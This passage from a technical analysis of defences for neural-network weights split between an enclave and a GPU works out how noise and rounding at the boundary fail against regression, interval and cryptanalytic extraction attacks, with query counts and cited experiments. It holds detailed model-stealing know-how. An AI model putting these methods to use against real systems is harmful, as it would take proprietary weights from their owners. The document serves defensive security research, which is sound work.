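All the losses so far come from distorting a network after training. If the maker applies the distortion during training, the weights can adapt to it. Later layers can learn to rely on directions that survive the distortion and to leave wider margins. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so trainers usually round in the forward pass and ignore the rounding when computing weight updates.

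Retraining can make a large difference at very low precision. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) tests a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose full-precision version averaged 65.1% on eight benchmarks. Rounding the finished model's weights to 2 bits reduced the average to 36–38%, while models trained with 2-bit weights averaged 62–63%. These experiments left the activations at 16 bits, so they show what retraining can do in general but don't measure the effect of distorting exposed activations.

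Two studies trained models with distorted activations at the split. *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images, compressing the activations to between 1 and 4 bits. One of its compression methods performed poorly at 1 bit but approached the original model's performance above 2 bits. At 3 and 4 bits it sometimes beat the original, perhaps because the rounding discouraged overfitting. In *TSFLora* (2026), which fine-tunes a model across a rounded boundary, accuracy rose from 2 to 4 bits and hardly changed from 4 to 8. At 2 bits, splits near the beginning or end of the network lost more accuracy than splits in the middle, but at 4 bits or more the position mattered much less.

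Unlike clever quantizers, retraining requires the maker to have the data and computing power to train the model again, though makers who already fine-tune a public model could add the distortion at that stage. Retraining can raise accuracy without making the error smaller, which is what a defender needs. But it may also lead the network to produce activations close to the quantizer's levels, so that rounding hardly changes them and the GPU's owner sees almost exact values. A maker who retrains for tolerance therefore has to measure r again afterwards, since the number of bits no longer indicates how much the boundary hides.

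## Random noise against the regression attack

For one linear layer and noise that averages to zero, the exact theory of ordinary regression shows that an attacker needs only about twice as many observations as they would without noise. After that, their copy of the layer is more accurate than the layer's own released output.

### Fitting a layer through the noise

The enclave takes an input x of d numbers, computes Wx and releases

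y = Wx + e,

where each entry of e is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance s², independent of x. The attacker collects n observations in the matrices X and Y, as before. Once n exceeds d, no table of weights fits every noisy observation exactly, so the attacker takes the one with the smallest total squared error. This method is called least squares, and its solution is

Ŵ = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹,

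where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. With n = d it reduces to Y X⁻¹, the formula for clean activations. Substituting Y = WX + E, where E holds the noise, gives

Ŵ = W + E Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹.

The term added to W is the weight error. It averages to zero because the noise does, and for any one output its covariance across the d weights is s²(X Xᵀ)⁻¹. Since X Xᵀ is a sum over observations, it grows in proportion to n, so the typical weight error shrinks like 1/√n and halves when the number of observations quadruples.

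In the earlier example the hidden weights were 2, −1, 0.6 and 3, and the attacker estimated them as 2.1, −0.8, 0.7 and 2.7 from two noisy answers. Suppose the attacker also records the outputs for the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2). The clean outputs are (4, 1.2) and (−2, 6), and the noisy ones are (3.8, 1.3) and (−2.1, 6.2). With all four inputs as the columns of X, X Xᵀ is six times the identity matrix, so each estimated weight is a sum of products divided by 6. The top-left weight comes out as (1.3 + 2.9 + 2 × 3.8)/6 = 1.97, and the others as −0.97, 0.67 and 2.97. The variance of each weight error falls from s²/2 to s²/6.

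Averaging many answers to one input is a special case of the regression. A defender can block averaging by fixing the noise for each input, but the attacker can still run the regression over different inputs.

### The surrogate overtakes the defended system

An attacker who wants a working copy cares less about the weights than about the error (Ŵ − W)x on a new input. For one output, the average of its square over the noise is s² xᵀ(X Xᵀ)⁻¹x. If the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). The average of xxᵀ for the new input is Σ, so the two cancel and leave the trace of a d × d identity matrix, which is d. The excess prediction error is therefore

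s² d/(n − d − 1)

for any n above d + 1. The result is classical, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a proof of a few lines.

The released activation has an error of variance s². The attacker's fit predicts the clean activation with an expected squared error of s²d/(n − d − 1). At n = 2d + 1 this equals s², so the fit is as accurate as the released activation, and each further observation improves it. Adding more noise doesn't change this crossover, because it increases the attacker's error and the honest user's error by the same factor.

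For a layer with 4,096 inputs the crossover comes at 8,193 observations, which a document of about 6,000 words can supply. The error then keeps falling:

| Observations (d = 4,096) | Surrogate's error variance divided by the noise variance | Time at 20 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4,507 | 10 | 4 minutes |
| 8,193 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| 45,057 | 0.1 | 38 minutes |
| 413,697 | 0.01 | 5.7 hours |
| 4,100,097 | 0.001 | 2.4 days |

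More noise does lengthen the attack if the attacker wants a copy of a fixed quality. To bring the surrogate's own distortion ratio down to a target t when the boundary uses r, they need

n = d + 1 + d · r/t

observations. With r = 0.04, the level at which the language models in *NoisyCoconut* came within 2–5% of their undisturbed accuracy, and t = 0.0001, which is about as fine as 8-bit rounding, n is 1.64 million, or 23 hours of generation. To push the number to a billion, which would take 19 months, the defender would need r = 24. The noise would then have 24 times the variance of the activation, and the network would be useless.

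Changing the shape of the noise distribution doesn't help the defender. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that, among zero-mean noise of a given variance, Gaussian noise is the hardest for an estimator, and least squares does no worse on any other kind. Correlating the noise between outputs doesn't help either, since the attacker fits each output separately.

Mourtada also proves that no method beats least squares in the worst case if the attacker knows nothing about the weights in advance. But an attacker who has the public model that the maker started from can subtract the public layer's prediction from each observation and fit only the change. If fine-tuning altered the weights by 1% in root-mean-square terms, the change contributes about 0.0001 of the activation's variance, and noise with r = 0.04 has 400 times that variance. Estimating the change with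 an error variance a tenth of the change's own variance takes about 16.4 million observations, or nine and a half days.

Noise hides a small private change much better than it hides a whole layer, unless the change has a simple structure. Fine-tuning methods that use little compute often restrict the change to a low-rank matrix, which a few directions describe completely. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has about 1/256 as many unknowns as the full matrix. An estimator that exploits this would need roughly 64,000 observations, which take less than an hour to collect.

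### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The formula assumes Gaussian inputs, but activations are not Gaussian. Mourtada derives a lower bound of s²d/(n − d + 1) that holds for every input distribution, so the crossover can come at most two observations earlier, at 8,191. It can come later if a few observations have far larger inputs than the rest, because these dominate the fit and the attacker effectively has fewer observations than they recorded.

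Sudjianto and Burakov simulated this with only five inputs, drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces very long vectors. The prediction error exceeded the formula's value by 35% at 12 observations, 20% at 27 and 7% at 95. For the same distribution with d = 4,096, a standard approximation for large matrices gives a crossover at about 9,500 observations instead of 8,193. The huge activations on particular tokens could have a similar effect in a language model, although a normalization step just before the shielded layer would remove most of it by giving every input the same length.

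### Directions that the traffic rarely visits

Activations from real text also vary much more in some directions than in others. Along a direction where the recorded inputs have variance λ, the weight error has variance s²/(λ(n − d − 1)). The attacker's weight error is therefore ten times the usual size in a direction with a hundredth of the usual variance.

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variances of feed-forward activations with a power law, in which the k-th strongest direction has variance proportional to k^(−α). With 4,096 directions and a fixed total variance, the total squared weight error is 4.4 times what it would be if all directions varied equally when α = 1, and about 2,200 times when α = 2. The excess prediction error is the same in each case because Σ cancels. The poorly estimated weights multiply activations that are nearly always close to zero.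 Mourtada proves the general result that an invertible linear change of the inputs leaves the prediction error unchanged.

How unevenly variance is spread across directions depends on which tensor the shielded layer reads. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured this in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million vectors each for attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, which is the running sum that residual connections carry from block to block. It left out a very small number of vectors with extreme lengths. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry appreciable variance, was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. Most weight matrices in a transformer read the residual stream, so the variance of their inputs is spread fairly evenly.

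*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable rank for the query, key and value activations in every attention layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank is the total sum of squares divided by the strongest direction's part of it, so one dominant direction can make it low. If a single direction holds half the total, the stable rank is 2 even when the rest is spread evenly over thousands of others. A low stable rank therefore doesn't imply that most of the weights are hard to estimate. The attention output matrix is the most likely to keep some badly determined weights, because its inputs are mixtures of the value activations.

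Those weights start to matter when the attacker uses the copy on inputs unlike the recorded ones. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) expresses the error on new inputs as the weight error weighted by the covariance of those inputs. If the new inputs vary equally in all directions, the excess prediction error equals the squared weight error. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) uses this equality to motivate its analysis.

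An attacker might record conversations in English and then run the copy on program code. After 413,697 observations, the copy's error would normally be 1% of the noise variance. If the new inputs have 1,000 times the recorded variance in 40 of the 4,096 directions, the error rises to about 11%, but the copy is still more accurate than the defended system. Uneven inputs are a bigger problem for an attacker who wants the exact weights or a small private change to them, since every direction then matters, but the device's owner can reduce the unevenness by running varied text through the device.

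### Larger inputs

The estimation problem doesn't limit the size of the inputs, so an attacker who can write the enclave's input can multiply every input by a constant c. The clean output grows by a factor of c while the noise stays the same, so the weight estimates are as accurate as if the noise variance were s²/c². In the small example, inputs ten times as large with the same noise give estimated weights of 2.01, −0.98, 0.61 and 2.97, and each error is a tenth of what it was.

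A defender who adds noise of a fixed size therefore has to limit the inputs as well. The enclave can scale down any input longer than a cap, but the cap has to allow the largest natural activations. In the made-up vector of the previous section, the ordinary values have a combined length of about 123. If the cap leaves room for one value of 1,000, as some tokens in real models require, the attacker can send ordinary-looking inputs about eight times as long as normal, which divides the effective noise variance by 67. Even with a cap at the natural length, an attacker who chooses the inputs can spread them evenly over all directions, which avoids the poorly determined weights that real text leaves.

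The enclave can instead scale the noise to the size of each vector it releases, which keeps r constant. It can also compute the normalization step that comes before attention and feed-forward layers in most transformers, which cancels any change in the input's overall size. These measures remove the advantage of large inputs, so the original formula applies and the crossover stays at 2d + 1.

### Layers that read a distorted value

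Noise hides only the weights of the layer that produced the tensor. Suppose the enclave holds two layers with weights A and B, and the GPU does some computation between them. The enclave releases Ax + e, and the GPU uses it to compute z, which goes back into the enclave as the input to B. The attacker can read z exactly from the GPU's memory. Although e changes z, the enclave multiplies B by this same z, so e adds no error to the equation for B. If the enclave releases Bz without adding noise to it, the attacker can recover B exactly from d independent observations.

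Each shielded layer therefore needs its own noise, and the accuracy losses accumulate as they do with several boundaries. The attacker needs hardly any more tokens, because each token supplies one observation for every shielded layer. The fraction d/(n − d − 1) applies to each layer, so a surrogate for the whole set overtakes the defended network at about the same 2d + 1 observations as a surrogate for one layer, where d is the width of the widest input. In a feed-forward block with an inner width of 16,384, the crossover for the last matrix comes at 32,769 observations, or 27 minutes of generation.

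Noise on one layer can help the attacker extract the weights of the next. Independent noise adds the same variance in every direction, including those in which real activations vary little. If the GPU passes the noisy values directly to another shielded layer, noise with r = 0.04 reduces the 2,200-fold penalty in weight error for α = 2 to about 23-fold.

The calculation changes if the enclave keeps the clean value for its own next layer and releases only a noisy copy. The attacker then records the input with errors, which biases the fit.

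### Weight recovery at finite precision

The experiments closest to this setting recovered weights from transformer activations distorted only by the computer's limited precision. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cryptographic scheme related to the enclave designs. The server's weights stay encrypted, and the client computes the non-linear functions on unencrypted activations. To protect the weights, the server puts the entries of each activation vector in a new random order before the client receives them.

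Li and colleagues matched the entries of nearly identical activation vectors by value, which let them put many vectors into one common order without learning what that order was. Guessing the order would have been infeasible, because hundreds of entries can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways. At every precision they reported, fewer than 3% of entries ended up in the wrong place. The estimated weights come out with their rows and columns shuffled, but this doesn't affect what the network computes. The rest of the attack is the linear fit described above.

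The experiments used two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with 14, 16 and 18 binary digits after the point. An error in the last digit is about 0.00006 at 14 digits and 0.000004 at 18. The attack used about 16 times as many queries as the widest layer has inputs, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m. The same number of queries to a commercial service would cost less than a dollar, by the paper's estimate. For well-spread inputs, 16 observations per input would reduce the prediction error to a fifteenth of the noise variance.

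The inputs in this attack are nearly identical, however, so almost all their variation is in a few directions. Li and colleagues therefore discarded the weakest directions before fitting. As they kept more directions, the weight error first fell, then rose once numerical errors in the weakest ones outweighed the information in them.

In most layers, the recovered weights differed from the true ones by only 0.0001 to 0.01 in absolute value, but the copies were much worse language models than the originals. On Wikipedia text, Pythia-70m had a perplexity of 31.8 and its copy 44.5, while GPT-2 had 21.1 and its copy 47.9. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning, the copy of Pythia-70m came within 0.7 of the original's perplexity and the copy of GPT-2 within 0.1.

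The first result was probably poor in part because the test inputs differed from the recorded ones. The attackers fitted the weights to activations that were close to one another, then tested them on ordinary text. In some cases 14 digits of precision gave smaller weight errors than higher precision. Li and colleagues attribute this to the coarser arithmetic, which made the inputs more varied, much as noise on one layer spreads the inputs of the next.

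Recovery was worse for GPT-2 than for Pythia-70m and generally worse for layers with more inputs. Li and colleagues expect it to get worse still as models grow, whereas the formula predicts only that wider layers need proportionally more observations. They tested no layer with more than GPT-2's 3,072 inputs, so their experiments don't show how bad the numerical problems become in wider layers.

A whole feed-forward block held in an enclave is harder to extract than a single matrix. In many recent language models, this block multiplies two learned projections of its input, one of them after a non-linear function, and then applies a third matrix. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered such blocks by choosing the inputs and observing the full outputs. A partition boundary gives an attacker this access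 if the enclave holds the block and accepts any input from the GPU, though Shi and Fu stress that an ordinary text interface does not.

With 64-bit arithmetic, the copies of six blocks from Qwen3-0.6B had median errors below 0.001% of the output's size, measured on an eighth of the outputs. When Shi and Fu ran four models' blocks at the lower precisions common in practice, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight. In the Qwen block, run in the 16-bit format BF16, only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. They recovered most of the directions almost perfectly but got a few completely wrong.

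In another experiment, which is closer to a defence at the boundary, they computed one Qwen block in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only the output. The median error was 0.8% with 32-bit outputs, 1.9% with ordinary 16-bit outputs and 8.0% with BF16, where they also had to loosen the attack's criteria. As the rounding became coarser, they spaced the inputs further apart to get usable differences between responses, from 0.003 with 64-bit outputs to 5 with BF16. An attacker who can't send large inputs couldn't do this.

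An error of 8% corresponds to a distortion ratio of 0.0064, which is small for one block, although Shi and Fu didn't test their copies on any task. But BF16 rounding alone changes an output by only about 0.15% of its size, so the copy was about 50 times less accurate than the output the attacker had observed. A linear fit would have become more accurate than the released output after 2d + 1 observations, whereas this attack was still much less accurate after nearly ten million queries. Shi and Fu made only one run per target with one method, so a better attack could close some of the gap. They estimate that 10 to 28 million queries, sent one at a time, would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

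## Rounding against the regression attack

Rounding always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker can't average the error away by repeating a query, as they can with fresh noise. But rounding also limits how large the error can be. Let w be one row of the hidden weights. If the enclave rounds w·x to the nearest multiple of a step Δ and releases y, the true value must lie between y − Δ/2 and y + Δ/2, whereas Gaussian noise never rules out any value completely.

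In the two-input example, the rounded second outputs were 4 for the input (1, 1) and −2 for (1, −1), so the attacker estimated the weights as 1 and 3 instead of 0.6 and 3. Because of the rounding, these outputs show only that w₁ + w₂ is between 3.5 and 4.5 and w₁ − w₂ is between −2.5 and −1.5. The pairs of weights that satisfy both conditions fill a diamond around (1, 3) with an area of 0.5. If the attacker then sends (3, 2), the true output is 7.8 and the enclave returns 8. The weights (1, 3) would give 9, so the attacker can rule them out. The pairs that fit all three outputs, including the true one, fill an area of 0.15, which is 70% smaller than before the third query.

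### Averages and intervals

An attacker can ignore the guarantee and run least squares as if the rounding errors were random noise. This works well when Δ is small compared with the spread of the outputs, because the errors are then nearly unrelated to the inputs. The formulas for random noise then apply with a variance of Δ²/12, including the crossover at about 2d + 1 observations.

With many observations, the intervals are much more informative than the average. Suppose the layer adds a constant c to one output, and the attacker already knows everything else about that output. Subtracting the known part from each rounded answer leaves an interval of width Δ that contains c. Least squares averages the centres of these intervals, and the error variance of the average is Δ²/(12n). The attacker can instead take the region where all the intervals overlap, which has an expected width of 2Δ/(n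 + 1). The error variance of its midpoint is

Δ²/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)).

With one observation both variances are Δ²/12. With 100 observations the midpoint's variance is 17 times smaller than the average's, and with 10,000 it is almost 1,700 times smaller.

Signal engineers have studied the general problem of reconstructing an unknown vector from its rounded inner products with known vectors. Here the unknown vector is a row of weights, and the known vectors are the recorded inputs. Engineers call an estimate consistent if rounding its predictions reproduces every recorded answer. For n measurements, *Error Decay of (almost) Consistent Signal Estimations from Quantized Gaussian Random Projections* (2014) gives an error that shrinks like 1/√n for linear reconstruction, which includes least squares. It also cites a bound that shrinks like 1/n for consistent estimates when the inputs are sampled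 sine waves. *Systematic DFT Frames* (2012) gives the same rates, stated as squared error, and cautions that the faster rate appears only when there are very many measurements per unknown.

Neither rate includes the constant a defender would need. For Gaussian inputs and a wide layer, both constants can be estimated with a standard approximation from the statistical physics of learning. The most accurate estimate is the average of all consistent rows, and its typical prediction error is about 0.55 · Δ · d/n. The typical error for least squares is about 0.29 · Δ · √(d/n), and for the released output it is 0.29Δ.

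| Observations (d = 4,096) | Time at 20 tokens a second | Error of least squares | Error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 34 minutes | 0.096Δ | 0.055Δ |
| 409,600 | 5.7 hours | 0.029Δ | 0.0055Δ |
| 4,096,000 | 2.4 days | 0.0091Δ | 0.00055Δ |

At a 4-bit boundary with a range of four standard deviations, r is 0.021. An attacker who wants a copy about as accurate as 8-bit rounding, with a distortion ratio of 0.0001, needs about 857,000 observations with least squares, or 12 hours of generation. The best estimate reduces this to about 113,000 observations, or an hour and a half. By this measure, rounding protects the weights less well than random noise of the same variance, since no estimator improves comparably on least squares against Gaussian noise.

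The shortcut takes more computing power than least squares, which solves for all 4,096 outputs with one large matrix calculation. To find consistent rows, the attacker has to solve a linear program (an optimization under linear inequalities) for each output, with 4,096 unknowns and two inequalities per observation. Averaging all the consistent rows is harder still, but a typical consistent row has only about 1.4 times the error of that average. An attacker could also start from the least-squares answer and adjust a row whenever one of its predictions falls outside its interval. On a device that produces observations for free, many attackers would wait longer and use least squares.

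In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used inequalities to extract the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token. The interface returned only the winning token but let the user add a bonus to chosen tokens, so each answer showed that the winner's score plus its bonus was at least as high as every other token's. By combining these inequalities, they recovered scores to almost 16 bits of precision with 5.4 queries per score. A binary search on one token at a time took 10 queries per score and reached only about 7 bits.

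They also counted bits to work out the minimum number of queries any attack on this interface must make. The same reasoning applies to rounding at a boundary. An output rounded to b bits can reveal at most b bits, so recovering a row of d weights with p bits each takes at least dp/b observations. For 4,096 weights of 16 bits and a 4-bit boundary, that is 16,384 observations, or 14 minutes of generation. With 1-bit outputs, it is 55 minutes. This minimum is too low to give the defender much assurance of safety.

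### When the attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker who can write the enclave's input can search for the point at which a rounded output jumps. In the small example, the input (t, 0) gives a second output of 0.6t, which the enclave returns as 0 until t reaches 0.8333 and as 1 just beyond it. By halving the range between 0 and 1 twenty times, the attacker locates the jump to within a millionth. The true output at the jump is 0.5, so dividing 0.5 by the position gives the weight, 0.6, correct to about six digits. Each further query adds a binary digit. Random noise blurs the position of the jump, which prevents this search.

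Capping the size of inputs helps against an attacker who magnifies them to drown out noise, but it doesn't stop the search, which in this example never uses inputs larger than 1. At 20 queries per weight, though, searching for every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take 336 million queries, so an attacker would probably fit the matrix by regression first and then use the search on a few weights that were still uncertain.

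### Coarse steps and the one-bit limit

When the rounding step is about as wide as the spread of the outputs, the rounding errors become correlated with the inputs. With Gaussian inputs, least squares then converges to a multiple of the true row. At 2 bits and a range of four standard deviations, every weight comes out 1.4% too large, however many observations the attacker collects. *Memoryless scalar quantization for random frames* (2018) describes a similar floor, where the error for Gaussian inputs falls towards a constant that is usually not zero but may be very small. Here the constant is harmless to the attacker, because a 1.4% error in scale corresponds to a distortion ratio of 0.0002, compared with about 0.33 for the released 2-bit outputs. The attacker also knows how the enclave rounds and can divide by 1.014.

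At one bit, the enclave releases only the sign of each output. The rows (0.6, 3) and (1.2, 6) then give the same sign for every input, so an attacker cannot tell them apart. The same is true if the layer adds a constant and the constant is doubled along with the weights. *Frame Permutation Quantization* (2009), which studies the related case of signs of differences between measurements, obtains its error bound by first removing the length of the unknown vector from the problem.

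An attacker can still estimate the direction of the row. For Gaussian inputs, by a classical result, the best estimate gives the wrong sign on about 0.44 · d/n of new inputs. Even least squares, applied to the signs as if they were ordinary outputs, recovers the direction, giving the wrong sign on about 0.24 · √(d/n) of inputs. After n = 409,600 observations of a layer with d = 4,096 inputs, these error rates are 0.44% and 2.4%.

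Losing the scale hinders the attacker little. The GPU also receives only signs, so a copy that reproduces the signs reproduces the defended network. To do better than the defended network, the attacker has to find one scale factor for each output, so there are 4,096 unknowns instead of 16.8 million. The public model the maker started from would supply good guesses, which a little training would improve. A designer might also send the root-mean-square size of each output vector to preserve accuracy. Once the attacker knows the directions, each size gives one linear equation in the squares of the scale factors, and a few thousand observations determine them all. Few existing networks would stay accurate with a one-bit boundary in any case.

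### Why rounding hides secrets in lattice cryptography

Cryptographers use rounding to protect secrets. A central problem in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, is learning with errors. The attacker sees random vectors a and the values a·s + e, where s is a secret vector of whole numbers and e is a small random error. A variant called learning with rounding replaces the random error with deterministic rounding. Someone recording a shielded layer sees the same kind of data, except that the values need not be whole numbers.

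The difference is that both cryptographic problems work modulo a number q, so the attacker sees only the remainder after division by q. Suppose the secret is the single number 37 and the attacker chooses a = 53, which gives a product of 1,961. If the enclave rounds this to the nearest ten and releases 1,960, only the whole number 37 fits. With a modulus of 100, the remainder is 61 and the enclave releases 60, which fits ten whole numbers below 100: 3, 20, 35, 37, 52, 54, 69, 71, 86 and 88.

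With one unknown, a few more answers would still single out 37. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody has found an efficient way to recover the secret. The modulus scatters the candidates that fit an answer over the whole range, so a guess that nearly fits may be far from the secret. Without a modulus, those candidates would form one connected slab, and each new answer would trim it. Averaging also fails, because a tiny change in the product can turn a remainder of 99 into 0.

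A defender can't simply reduce the activations by a modulus, because the GPU needs the actual values to continue the computation. Treating 1,961 as 61 would ruin the result. A modulus larger than any activation would hide nothing, since it would leave every value unchanged. The modulus is useful only if the enclave can undo its effect later, which makes it part of a mask.

A network is easier to attack when its secret weights are whole numbers, the same property that makes the lattice problem useful to cryptographers. Carlini and colleagues consider production models whose weights are stored with only 4 or 8 bits each. Their attack recovers a model's last layer only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, and in principle just one such matrix would put every weight on the grid of allowed values. They note that finding this matrix is NP-hard in general and that similar problems underlie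 public-key cryptography, but that particular cases might still be easy.

At a partition boundary, the attacker sees both the layer's inputs and its outputs, so there is no unknown matrix. Rounding to the quantization grid can then turn a good estimate of the weights into an exact one. Suppose a row's 4-bit weights sit on levels half a standard deviation apart, the boundary activations are also quantized to 4 bits, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. After about 53,000 observations, or 44 minutes, the typical error of a least-squares weight estimate is a twelfth of the distance between levels. Rounding each estimate to the nearest level then recovers nearly all, and probably every one, of the 16.8 million weights.

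### Cryptanalytic extraction

If the enclave holds several layers with ReLU functions between them, the attacker can't fit one matrix to the traffic. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant until a neuron switches on or off, which creates a kink in the function. Cryptanalytic extraction uses chosen queries to find these kinks and compute the weights from them. Since the 2020 attack that started this line of work, researchers have extended the method to deeper networks, other activation functions and convolutional networks. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks and adds a way to recover a convolutional network's architecture along with its weights.

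In the 2020 attack, the attacker moves along a line through input space and compares the output at the middle of a segment with the average of the outputs at its ends. If they differ by more than about 10⁻⁸, the segment contains a kink, which the attacker locates by repeated halving. The slopes on the two sides of a kink differ by a multiple of the weights of the neuron that switches there, so measuring the slopes with very small input changes gives those weights up to an unknown factor. The attacker then works out on which side of its kink each neuron is active and fits the last layer by least squares. For deeper networks, the attacker repeats this layer by layer. The attack recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries.

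All of this relies on tiny differences between outputs, which rounding erases. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this defence and then designed an attack against it in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They rounded a network's single output to a step of 2^(1−N). They call N the number of bits, but it is roughly the number of binary digits after the point, not the number of bits in an ordinary quantizer. At N = 16 the step is about 0.00003.

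They first ran the 2020 attack on three small architectures, training each from three random starting points. It succeeded in eight of nine runs at N = 64 and in none at N = 32, where rounding changed the average output by only about one part in ten billion. For comparison, they rounded the network's weights instead of its outputs. The attack still worked almost every time at 16 bits, because a network with rounded weights is made of linear pieces with measurable slopes, and failed only at 8 bits.

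The adapted attack, called step-spacing, moves the input much farther than the original attack does, so that the rounded output passes through many levels. The attacker counts the levels, multiplies by the step size and divides by the distance to get the slope. If the output rises by 64 steps of 0.01 over a distance of 2, the slope is 0.32. The count is off by at most one step, so the error is about 1.5%. The attacker also checks the midpoint to make sure that no kink lies in between. The attacker measures slopes at many points along random lines and takes the differences between neighbouring points. Each large difference is a multiple of some neuron's weights. The attacker groups about 200 of these differences by direction and takes the median of each group, which gives one estimate per neuron.

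The table shows the adapted attack's results on networks with one hidden layer. The notation 20-10-1 means 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output.

| N | Mean output error for the user | 2020 attack, all networks | Adapted attack, 20-10-1 | Adapted attack, 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | – | 8 of 9 | – | – |
| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
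| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The adapted attack counted as successful if the copy's average error was below half the average size of the output, which is a generous threshold. The best copies had errors of around 0.01% at N = 32 and below 10% at N = 20. A wider 80-40-1 network, trained only once, showed the same pattern, with errors of 12% at N = 32, 35% at N = 18 and 68% at N = 16. The error rose even though the attack used more queries, 31.5 million at N = 16 compared with 7.7 million at N = 32. Even the smaller number is more than 2,000 queries for each of the network's roughly 3,300 parameters.

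Noman and colleagues attribute the failure at coarse settings to the kinks. As the step grows, the attacker has to move further to pass enough levels, and eventually can't avoid crossing a kink. They conclude that a defender needs N of 16 or less, although the abstract gives 18 as the safe limit, and the adapted attack succeeded in five of six runs at N = 18. They report that neither attack works at N = 8, and recommend that setting to users who can accept an output error of 0.1%.

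One of their experiments contradicts this. They extended the adapted attack to a network with two hidden layers, 10-15-15-1, and ran it from one starting point. The copy's error was 11.7% at N = 32, 12.2% at N = 16 and 11.4% at N = 8, all well within the definition of success. The attack failed only at N = 4. The errors hardly change between N = 32 and N = 8, so something other than rounding was probably limiting the copy's accuracy. The kinks don't explain the result well either, since this network has 30 hidden neurons and the two in the table have 10 and 20. A single run can't establish that deeper networks are easier to extract from rounded outputs, but it makes N = 8 a poor choice for a defender who wants a guarantee.

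These are toy networks, trained briefly on random data, and each query returns a single number. A shielded block in a language model returns thousands of numbers per query, each a separate measurement of the same neuron's kink, which should help the attacker. But an ordinary 8-bit quantizer with a range of four standard deviations has an average error of about 1%, which is ten times coarser than N = 8 and falls between the setting where the two-layer attack succeeded and the one where it failed. A single linear layer has no kinks, so it doesn't present the obstacle that stopped the adapted attack on the smaller networks.

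They also consider rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close the value is to each neighbouring level. This blurs the jumps and weakens the interval method, but the average of repeated answers then converges to the exact value. The error variance averages Δ²/6, twice that of ordinary rounding, so honest users lose more accuracy. Their other suggestion, limiting the number of queries, suits an internet service. On the owner's device, a limit low enough to stop a regression attack on a linear layer would cut off honest users within minutes.

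Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* when they argue that limiting output precision does not in general prevent extraction. They broke a different defence, TraintoDefend, which trains neurons to have similar weights so that attackers confuse them. The existing attack recovered none of the protected layer in six small networks. After they changed only the rule for grouping the measurements, it recovered the whole layer in all six, up to the sign of each neuron's weights. With both rounding and TraintoDefend, the first attack failed because of a detail of its method, and the information needed to recover the weights was still available.

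### Rounded models and bare labels

An earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues, in 2024, also involved quantization of a full-sized language model, but it tested a different attack, which measures the size of the model's internal vectors. A language model's last layer turns an internal vector of h numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so all the score vectors lie in a space of only h dimensions, and an attacker who collects more than h of them can measure h. Carlini and colleagues did this with Llama-7B, for which h is 4,096, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They recovered the same dimension with the same number of queries each time.

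However, the experiment quantized only the model. Each version still returned unrounded scores, which lie in a space of h dimensions regardless of the precision of the weights. Finding h is also much easier than finding the weights. The experiment therefore shows that running a model at low precision doesn't hide its size, but it provides little evidence about rounding the values that an enclave releases.

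The coarsest answer a model can return is the predicted label alone. A 2025 attack was claimed to extract ReLU networks from labels in a number of steps polynomial in their size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that deep networks contain neurons that almost never switch off, and that the number of queries needed to observe one switching grows exponentially with depth. Their method instead infers the effect of such neurons from the next layer. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the 2025 attack enough to recover the weights of two 64-neuron layers, up to sign, from labels in under five hours, using about two billion queries.

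## Distortion that biases the attacker's estimate

Fresh noise and rounding slow a regression attack but do not stop it. Some other distortions bias the estimate no matter how many observations the attacker collects, and a few of these reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. Their protection is limited, however, because they replace the secret layer with a slightly different one that the attacker can copy.

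### The part that does not average out

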